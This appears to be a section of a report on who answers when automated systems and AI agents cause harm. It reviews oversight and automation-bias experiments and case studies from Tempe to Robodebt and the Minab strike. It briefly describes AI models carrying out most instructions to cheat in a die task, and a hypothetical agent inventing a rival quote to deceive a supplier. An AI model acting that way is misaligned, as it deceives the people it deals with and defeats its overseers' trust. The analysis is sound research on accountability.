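The students failed to check the program even though they underestimated its reliability. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so excessive faith in the program does not explain these errors. This is discouraging for rules such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which relies partly on keeping overseers aware of automation bias.

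### Expecting an interview

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used a similar simulated flight in *Accountability and automation bias*. They told some students beforehand that they would have to justify their performance, and told others that they would not. Some of the accountable students had to justify their overall performance, some the accuracy of their responses, and others their speed or their work with the joystick.

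Students who had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for speed or joystick work did not help in the same way. If the logistics officer's commander asks only how fast her agent fills orders, that accountability gives her no new reason to check part numbers.

The results were weaker with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that telling them they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance, possibly because pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator, so an experimenter's questions add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did make fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

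Both experiments had an experimenter in the building, which Wilkins (2019) tried to avoid in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*. Forty people played a resource-sharing game with a software partner. Half of them expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures: how much they shared, the player's score and the software's score. However, the group expecting an interview did not feel significantly more prepared to justify its decisions. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of expecting an interview from the effect of thinking that someone is recording them, which may change people's behaviour by itself.

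Wilkins found only two earlier experiments on accountability among people working with automation, and notes that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. An experiment takes an hour or two, but an officer might supervise an agent for three years.

None of these participants risked a reprimand or a lost job. In Bovens's terms, they had an actor's duty to explain but faced hardly any consequences. The experiments therefore show how people respond when they expect to be questioned, but not how the prospect of punishment would change that response. Punishment might make an officer more vigilant, or it might lead her to hide mistakes she finds.

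### Whom she answers to, and for what

There is much more research on accountability between people. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed it and found that accountability can improve judgement, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Accountability works best when people learn of it before they form an opinion and do not know what their audience thinks. They then try to anticipate objections from any direction. People who know their audience's view tend to adopt it, and people who learn they are accountable only after committing themselves tend to defend what they have done.

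Naming an accountable officer before an AI agent goes live gets the timing right. The timing is wrong when an officer inherits an agent that is already running, or learns after an accident that she was accountable for it. Choosing whom the officer should answer to is harder. If the logistics officer reports to a commander who has told everyone how much he likes the agent, the easiest way to satisfy him is to find that it works. It would be better for her to answer to an auditor with no stake in the project.

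Lerner and Tetlock also distinguish accountability for a process from accountability for an outcome. An officer accountable for the process has to show that she checked the agent sensibly, while one accountable for the outcome has to show that the right valves arrived. They favour process accountability, because people who expect questions about their reasoning examine it more critically. People who must defend a result may instead put more effort into a failing plan, hoping it will succeed. Outcomes also depend partly on luck, so an officer who never looks at her agent's orders may still have a perfect record for a year.

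*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three experiments in which people made judgements from several cues. Holding people accountable for their process led to better judgements than holding them accountable for the outcome when each cue could be weighed separately, but not in complex tasks where the meaning of one cue depended on the others. Having to justify each step helps people reason analytically, but some problems require recognising a whole pattern. Checking a part number resembles the simple tasks, while noticing that an agent's harmless-looking reservations add up to a shortage may be more like the complex ones.

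The complaint in *The Strategist* is that Australia's policy settings hold officials accountable for outcomes when they should answer for testing and supervision. The experiments mostly support that change as a way to get officials to take care, but they don't show who should explain a bad outcome to the people it harmed.

### Guessing at aircraft

Knowledge of AI might help someone supervising a military system judge when to reject its advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at each aircraft. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer.

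People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with some background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

The pattern is plausible, but there is little evidence for it among participants with high scores. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Much of the advice was also right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, and the curve shows how much people relied on AI rather than how often it misled them.

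Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin measured mistakes directly in a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the survey group did so in 9.0%.

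Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when testing was unfinished. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference. The extent of testing hardly affected how often comparable members of the public changed their answers.

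Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered in 2025, while the public answered in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar to many people. The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds without time pressure, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, against 52% for the public, which is close to chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment should remove some of this difference. In the same analysis, a person's background in AI had no significant effect, so knowledge of AI may not be what protected the cadets.

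Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make excessive distrust a bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure is probably misleading, because it seems to count participants as rejecting correct advice when they had already given the same answer and kept it. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45% of them, or roughly 1,580 trials. The analysis covers 1,592 trials, about the same number, so it must include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant.

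### Principals who set a vague goal

Other experiments have looked at the person who gives an agent its instructions. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a standard test of honesty in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and reported each result, so nobody could catch an individual lying. They earned one cent for reporting a one and up to six cents for reporting a six.

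In the main experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report for them. They instructed the machine in one of three ways:

| How participants reported | What they had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Report each roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | State what the machine should report for each number | About 75% |
| Training data | Choose one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
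| A goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people let them choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

Köbis and colleagues think that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats. Writing "if I roll a two, report a six" makes the cheating hard to ignore, whereas turning a dial towards profit leaves the method to the machine. This explanation is persuasive but unproven, and the researchers found no clear pattern when they asked participants about their moral emotions. The options differed in number as well as vagueness. The dial had seven settings, so if only the most accurate one counted as honest, a person choosing at random would be honest about 14% of the time. Part of the drop in honesty may therefore reflect how many dishonest settings were available.

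Even so, the result is a reason for concern about agents that are given goals. Suppose the logistics officer tells her agent to get brake valves at the lowest possible price, and it invents a rival quote to push the supplier down. She can truthfully say she never asked it to lie. If an inquiry considers only her instructions, she benefits from keeping them vague. The inquiry should also examine what her goal left open and whether she had reason to expect the agent to act dishonestly. Baum and colleagues' requirement that a principal write down limits in advance would help, because it would force her to consider them.

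People were less likely to request cheating when they wrote instructions in ordinary language than when they used the dial. Of the 390 people who wrote instructions for the die task, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and the rates were similar for human and machine agents. Across this experiment and a similar one about taxes, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. AI models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on the particular lie, added to the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder to be honest was less effective.

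The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer systems have replaced, so these percentages may not describe current agents. The result for people is more likely to hold over time. An organisation that replaces clerks with software loses people who might have refused a dishonest order, so more depends on whoever gives the order.

Participants could earn at most 60 cents from the ten rolls and faced no penalty for lying. The experiment therefore shows how people instruct machines when nobody will hold them to account. It did not test whether a named officer, whose instructions stay on file, would be as tempted.

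### Blame for a shared mistake

If an agent and its supervisor both fail, the public may not blame them equally. Awad, Levine and their co-authors (2020) described hypothetical crashes to participants in which a car killed a pedestrian. In the crucial cases, one driver was a person and the other a machine. The main driver failed to swerve, and the second driver, whose job was to correct mistakes, failed to step in. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal role from 0 to 100.

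When both drivers erred, people held the human more responsible than the machine, by about 17 points among 786 participants in the first study. The machine also received less blame when it had a human partner. As the main driver, its blame rating was 57 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup, even though it had done the same thing in both cases. When only one driver erred, people mainly blamed that driver, whether human or machine.

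The effect shrank in later studies, to about 11 points when 375 people read realistic newspaper articles and to 2.6 points in a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The direction was the same each time, but a gap of 2.6 points would probably matter little to a jury that had heard days of evidence. Awad and Levine expect juries to let manufacturers off too lightly, so they favour federal safety rules instead. The first study supports that expectation more strongly than the last.

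*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports the more troubling result that participants mainly blamed the driver even though they recognised that automation had made her less able to avoid the crash. Ordinary people can therefore create a moral crumple zone even when they understand the driver's situation.

Participants in these studies knew that the crashes were invented, and none of them had to punish anyone. They rated blame and causation but not who owed an explanation, so the results cover only part of accountability. The results still suggest that naming one officer as accountable for an AI agent may draw blame away from the contractor who built it.

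### When oversight protects the system

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made entirely by machines, some tell staff to use their own discretion, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Citing research on how people use algorithms, Green argues that these policies all rely on people to do things the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and overruling it only when it is wrong.

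He thinks this makes the policies worse than useless. A government that could not defend letting an algorithm decide who gets a benefit can still adopt the algorithm by promising that an official will check each decision. The promise reassures the public and makes a flawed system look legitimate. When the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved its output, even though the agency and vendor made the more important choices.

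Skitka's flight experiment illustrates his worry. The program was right about 88 of the 100 events, so it would have scored 88 by acting on its own advice. The students who supervised it averaged 88.7. They caught nearly half of its 12 mistakes but failed on about five events for which its advice was correct. This arrangement could truthfully have been described in a policy as human oversight, even though the students improved the result by less than one event in a hundred.

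The students' job was arguably badly designed. They had to carry out every correct instruction by hand while steering with a joystick, so any lapse of attention lost a point. If the program had acted by itself and the students had only stepped in to correct it, catching the same share of its mistakes and never overruling it wrongly, the combined score would have been about 93.6. That estimate is optimistic, because people with less to do may pay less attention. But it shows that the same reviewers can add almost nothing or a good deal, depending on how an organisation divides the work.

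Other evidence also suggests that oversight can improve. Holding students accountable for accuracy reduced their errors, and the West Point cadets followed bad advice about half as often as the public. A 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an AI's output and verify it independently. Complicated explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, traces the problem to users, technical design and organisations. An accountable officer may be able to retrain the users but often has little power over the design or the organisation.

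None of this refutes Green, who does not claim that oversight can never work. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works, and to submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before deploying the algorithm. Supporters of human oversight tend to assume that it helps unless someone shows otherwise, but Green would put the burden of proof on the agency.

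His demand is reasonable, and for many systems it would be cheap to meet. A department could plant errors among several hundred past orders, have its usual reviewers supervise the agent at normal speed, and compare the result with the agent working alone. It should count both the errors the reviewers caught and the good orders they spoiled. The test should last weeks rather than an hour, because reviewers get bored on the job. It should also include sequences of orders that look harmless individually, which the experiments with aircraft and dice did not examine.

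## Case reports: who answered when automated systems did harm

After a real accident, unlike in the experiments on blame, courts, inquiries and employers decide who must explain it and who pays. Who deserves the blame for an algorithm's harm is a separate question from who gets it, according to an article in MIT Technology Review. Case reports mostly show who was blamed, and the better ones also show how much control that person had.

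### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) studied journalistic and official accounts of accidents involving automated systems. She argues that a human operator can protect a technology by absorbing the blame, much as the front of a car protects the people inside by crumpling in a collision. She introduced the term "moral crumple zone" to describe this.

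One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor. But managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident, and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

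Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The wings then met the air at such a steep angle that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and was replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

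Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The blame went to its manufacturer. Technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. At Three Mile Island and on Flight 447, the operators could see that something was wrong, reporters covered the accidents at once, and the automation mostly did what its designers intended.

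Elish relies on headlines and official reports about a few famous accidents, so she cannot say how often this happens. The operators she describes made real mistakes, but she argues that people treated those mistakes as the whole explanation, when designers and managers had made the errors far more likely.

### Tempe: the safety driver and the company

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and that she might seek charges against the driver.

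The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, published its full findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and discarded its record of her movement each time the classification changed. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Once it detected the danger, it delayed braking for a second, as they had programmed it to do to prevent needless emergency stops. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking while its software was driving, and according to Elish, that braking would probably have stopped the car in time.

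Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and looked up roughly a second before the impact. She said she had been checking the screen showing the software's status, but police found that her phone had been streaming a television programme. The board gave her inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision of safety drivers and lack of adequate measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one a few months earlier, and its managers rarely watched the video that could have revealed distracted drivers. The board also criticised Arizona for weak oversight of the tests.

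In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family.

Vasquez had some control over the outcome, since an attentive driver would have had a good chance of avoiding the crash. But Uber had far more control over the risk of such a crash. It gave her a monotonous job, removed the colleague who might have kept her alert, disabled a safety system and hardly checked on her. Vasquez was the only person prosecuted. Because of her plea, no criminal trial examined how much Uber's decisions had contributed, and the public got its best explanation from the safety board.

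### Benavides: a jury divides responsibility

A civil jury reached a different result in a crash with a similarly inattentive driver. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

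Formally, the driver was responsible. When Tesla released its Autosteer software in 2015, Elon Musk said that drivers could not give up responsibility, but also that it was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off". Tesla blamed only McGee, while lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family argued that the company had oversold Autopilot and let people use it on roads it was not designed for.

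In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal, and no appeal court appears to have ruled yet.

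The jury held the human more responsible than the machine's maker, as people did in the experiments. But a civil court can divide responsibility, whereas the Arizona prosecutor had to decide separately whether each party had committed a crime. The plaintiffs could also demand evidence. Their expert recovered crash data from the car's computer that Tesla had said it could not find, which helped them show what Autopilot had detected.

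The verdict is a poor guide to other cases. Two California juries had cleared Tesla in Autopilot trials in 2023, and most such claims settle or otherwise never reach a jury. If Uber had not settled with Herzberg's family, a jury might have divided responsibility in the Tempe case too.

### Robodebt: an average that created debts

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that claimed money back from people who had received welfare benefits. It used a rule-based calculation, with no machine learning or modern AI. The government announced it in 2015, expanded it in 2016 and stopped relying on its central calculation in November 2019.

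Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office usually held only a total for the year. The scheme divided that total by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight. If that figure differed from what the person had reported, the system sent them a request to explain the difference. If they could not, it calculated a debt.

Suppose a woman works for the first half of the year and earns $2,000 a fortnight, or $26,000 in total. She then loses her job, truthfully reports no income, and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the rest of the year. For simplicity, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight.

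- Her actual income while on the benefit is zero, so she is entitled to the full $500 and owes nothing.
- Averaging gives her an income of $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 in every fortnight.
- That is $900 above the limit, which would cut her benefit by $450, to $50.
- Over 13 fortnights, the scheme concludes that she was overpaid 13 × $450 = $5,850.

Averaging works only for people whose income is steady, and many people on benefits have irregular work. Before Robodebt, officials investigated mismatches in the data and might ask an employer for pay records. Under the scheme, recipients had to find old payslips themselves to disprove the debt. The arithmetic had no bug, but people had chosen to treat an average as proof.

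Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014 that the proposed averaging did not comply with the law, but the scheme went ahead. Officials gave the Commonwealth Ombudsman misleading information when he examined it in 2017. In November 2019 the government conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt based on averaging was not valid.

A Royal Commission into Robodebt, led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It used its legal powers to compel evidence from ministers and department heads, and it heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that Scott Morrison, who proposed it to cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme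 needed new legislation. Morrison rejected this finding. Holmes also criticised Kathryn Campbell, who had run the department that operated the scheme, for failing to act on signs that it was unlawful.

Campbell resigned from a later job in Defence shortly after the report. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Officials still in the public service faced penalties such as reprimands, fines and demotions, but the commission could not penalise those who had left. Holmes had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate them but reversed that decision in February 2025. No minister or official appears to have gone to prison over the scheme.

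The government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. It agreed to cancel or refund the debts, and a class action added A$112 million in compensation, or less than A$300 per person. In September 2025, after evidence from the Royal Commission led lawyers to reopen that settlement, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, with taxpayers bearing all these costs.

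Robodebt had accountable people, since each department had a secretary and a minister whom parliament could question. But for several years the people who asked questions either lacked the power to compel answers or accepted the ones they were given. A register naming an owner for the system would have helped a welfare recipient find the right office, but the owner might have given the same false assurances that the Ombudsman received.

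### Minab: a school and an old record

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes the attack as the deadliest reported strike of the war. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg reporting, gives estimates of 150 to 175 dead, at least 123 of them children.

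American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps staff find and manage targets. O'Connor (2026) recounts in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The first day's rate was at least one target every 86 seconds. Staff could have had longer than 86 seconds to check the school, because many people worked in parallel and staff may have prepared some targets beforehand, but checking every target properly would have required a large staff.

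The cause of the mistake is less certain. According to Erfan, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that investigators had found outdated intelligence and satellite images, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI all contributed. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, says the basic problem was that the military's record did not reflect changes to the site. Palantir denies there is evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Nobody has publicly established whether Maven recommended the school as a target or only displayed an old entry that a person had already marked as one.

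An old record can cause such a disaster without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence staff misidentified the building, and the databases meant to catch the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six other people. If Maven contributed at Minab, it may have moved an old error through the process faster than people could catch it.

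Human approval is also only partly documented. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) explains that under current American practice, AI may help identify targets, but a person makes the final decision to attack. There is no public evidence that Maven launched the strike by itself, but the names of those who approved it, what they saw and how long they had are not public either. If the screen showed a military site, their approval would have added as little as the logistics officer's approval of valves she had no reason to refuse. Witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

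The Pentagon has not published a conclusion blaming AI for the strike, and the leaked findings list reliance on AI as one cause among several, so headlines such as IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) go too far. Blaming the software could also protect the people who cut the civilian-protection staff. Former officials quoted by O'Connor instead say that the systems largely performed as programmed and that the humans may have been unable to keep up. People explained Three Mile Island the same way, and this explanation could leave an analyst or a junior officer blamed for a pace that senior leaders chose.

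The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to CNN reporting relayed by The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress wanted the results. By October the report had been almost finished for months, but advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had not released it by 26 November, and no one is publicly known to have faced consequences.

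The chain of command identifies people who could answer for the strike, but their superiors control whether the public hears from them. Within a chain of command, someone can answer much faster. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Information from his snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted radio messages was consistent, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Ramos knew what information he was relying on and whom to tell, but at Minab that knowledge may be spread across an intelligence agency, a software platform and several headquarters.

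### Drones that chose their targets in Ukraine

In two reported cases from Ukraine, drones chose their targets after people launched them. The earlier case took place near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024 and became public in June 2026. Ukrainian forces reportedly launched ten drones that cut their communications link, searched for targets and attacked Russian soldiers. The drones killed at least two soldiers, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*.

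The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. If the test happened, either someone in authority approved an exception or a unit ignored the policy, and no public account establishes which. Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." By his description, people chose the area where everyone would die, even if software picked the order. Whoever chose it should have to explain how they knew that only soldiers were inside.

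In the later case, a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three civilians: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation by The New York Times, which relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. It carried a camera and a small Nvidia computer but no antenna through which an operator could have steered it. The computer was not encrypted, so the experts could view its stored terrain images and read code showing which kinds of targets it had been trained to attack.

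They believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and that the drone then chose its final target, such as propane tanks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts think these are the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop. The evidence is detailed, but it comes from one side in the war, and the newspaper's photographs show the wreckage of other drones.

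Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended these deaths, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He argues that they will be hard to prosecute because criminal law focuses on intent tied to a particular attack, and he wants new duties for states and liability for the companies that build such weapons. He is right that intent would be hard to prove, but he gives the operators too much benefit of the doubt. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), they directed the drone to a specific petrol station. Anyone can foresee that there will be people at a petrol station in a city. Even if the drone selected which tank to hit, whoever sent it there with no way to call it back has to answer for that decision.

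The larger obstacle is that nobody outside Russia knows who the operators were. Small Wars Journal warns that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned a good deal from the computer about what the drone was looking for, but they have not publicly named the person who programmed it or the commander who authorised the mission. The Russian state would be responsible for any unlawful attack by its forces. The commander would bear command responsibility only if the operators committed a crime.

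### Whether blame followed control

| Case | Who decided | Accountable on paper | Forum | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Uber managers designed the tests; Vasquez failed to intervene | Safety driver and Uber | Safety board; criminal court | Vasquez: probation. Uber: private settlement, no charges |
| Key Largo, 2019 | McGee drove; Tesla designed and sold Autopilot | Driver | Federal jury | McGee: private settlement. Tesla: $243 million award, which it contests |
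| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Ministers and senior officials | Ministers and department secretaries | Courts; Royal Commission; Public Service Commission | Misconduct findings and some penalties; compensation from public funds |
| Minab, 2026 | People in the US chain of command, not publicly identified | US chain of command | Pentagon investigation, unreleased by 26 November | None publicly known |
| Chasiv Yar, 2024 | Unknown; Ukraine has not confirmed the test | Ukrainian commanders | None known | None known |
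| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Unidentified Russian operators and commanders | Russian commanders and the Russian state | Ukrainian investigators | None known |

Tempe fits Elish's idea best, because the only person convicted of a crime had the least power over how the tests worked. Robodebt fits it badly, because the Royal Commission put most of the blame on people who had designed, approved or defended the scheme, although their penalties were light compared with the harm. In Key Largo, the driver bore most of the responsibility, but the company bore most of the cost. The three military cases are not yet evidence for or against the idea, because nobody has publicly established who controlled what.

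Blame reached higher levels of the organisation where an outsider could force it to hand over evidence. The Benavides jury saw crash data, and the Royal Commission read internal legal advice. In Tempe, the safety board also uncovered Uber's failings, but it had no power to punish the company, and the prosecutor had already decided not to charge it. So a strong investigation may not be enough to hold an organisation accountable if another body decides on the consequences. This is only a plausible pattern, because there are so few cases and the forums differed in what they were allowed to decide.

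These cases are also a selected sample. They became famous because people died, a trial took place or a government fell into disgrace. Suppose automated systems cause 1,000 harmful incidents and an operator unfairly takes the blame in 100 of them. If journalists cover half of those 100 but only 5% of the other 900, they will report 50 cases with a moral crumple zone and 45 without one. A reader would think that operators unfairly take the blame more than half the time, when the true rate is 10%.

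The bias could also run the other way. An employee who loses her job over a software error may sign a confidentiality agreement, and a company that settles early may never have to explain itself in public. An official who notices a fault, apologises and fixes it rarely makes the news. Famous crashes also don't measure how dangerous automation is overall, and Elish herself notes that it has made flying much safer. American regulators have collected reports of crashes involving automated driving systems since 2021, which helps to count the harm. To learn who usually answers for it, they would also have to record who gave the victims an explanation and who was penalised.

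## Agents that cross organisational boundaries, and how their acts can be traced to a person

When AI agents trade or publish online, outsiders may see what the agents did but not know who sent them, as with the drone in Zaporizhzhia. How hard it is to find out depends largely on which rules the agents' owners share.

### Three settings

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

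Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system. Its managers can demand any agent's logs, as the logistics officer's commander can. This remains true if a vendor hosts the software, because Reid and colleagues treat the vendor and its customer as jointly deploying one agent. Outsiders need a court or a parliamentary committee to compel an explanation.

In federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under rules they have negotiated or a marketplace has set. An agreement covers what the members promise and how they settle disputes, and shared technology covers things like message formats and identities. Walmart is already close to this, using agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, although people still negotiate for the suppliers. If Defence and the valve supplier both joined a marketplace, each could demand any explanation the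 marketplace's rules provided for, such as signed records of a disputed sale. The ambulance service waiting for a valve could demand one only if the rules also let outsiders complain.

In open environments, agents interact on public infrastructure that no central body governs, and no one has promised to explain what an agent did. A person harmed there has to rely on the general law, which is of little help unless they can identify someone to bring a claim against. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to treat every unknown agent they meet there as potentially hostile.

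An organisation can move into a more open setting without deploying anything new. For example, a retailer that builds a customer-service agent for human customers may believe it governs the whole system, but part of that system belongs to someone else once a customer sends their own agent to ask for a refund.

### Principal attribution failure

After an incident, an investigator needs to know which agent caused it and on whose behalf that agent was acting. Reid and colleagues use the term principal attribution failure for cases in which the agent at fault is known but nobody can link it to an accountable principal. They give three causes:

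- **Shared credentials:** the agent acts through an account that several principals share, or that belongs to none of them. If three workshops' agents all log in to the supplier's site as "defence-parts", the supplier's log cannot distinguish them.
- **Several users and no record per task:** forty mechanics can send requests to one agent, and its log shows an order for 200 valves but not which mechanic asked for them.
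- **Identities not linked to a principal:** each agent has its own number, but nobody recorded who answers for it.

Reid and colleagues regard all three as gaps that mature identity standards can already close within one organisation. Finding the cause of harm can be harder, even with a complete log. Sometimes many reasonable actions combine to cause the harm, and no single step is decisive. An inquiry with perfect records of every principal could then identify people to question but would not find a culprit.

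Even if two organisations each keep careful records, those records may not link to each other. Defence might list a purchase under an order number while the supplier lists it under a chat session, with nothing to connect the two entries.

Identifying the principal may also not be enough, because the principal is often an organisation. A forum that wants an explanation then needs to trace the act from the organisation to a particular official, such as the Accountable Officer in Defence.

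### Six agents and twenty researchers

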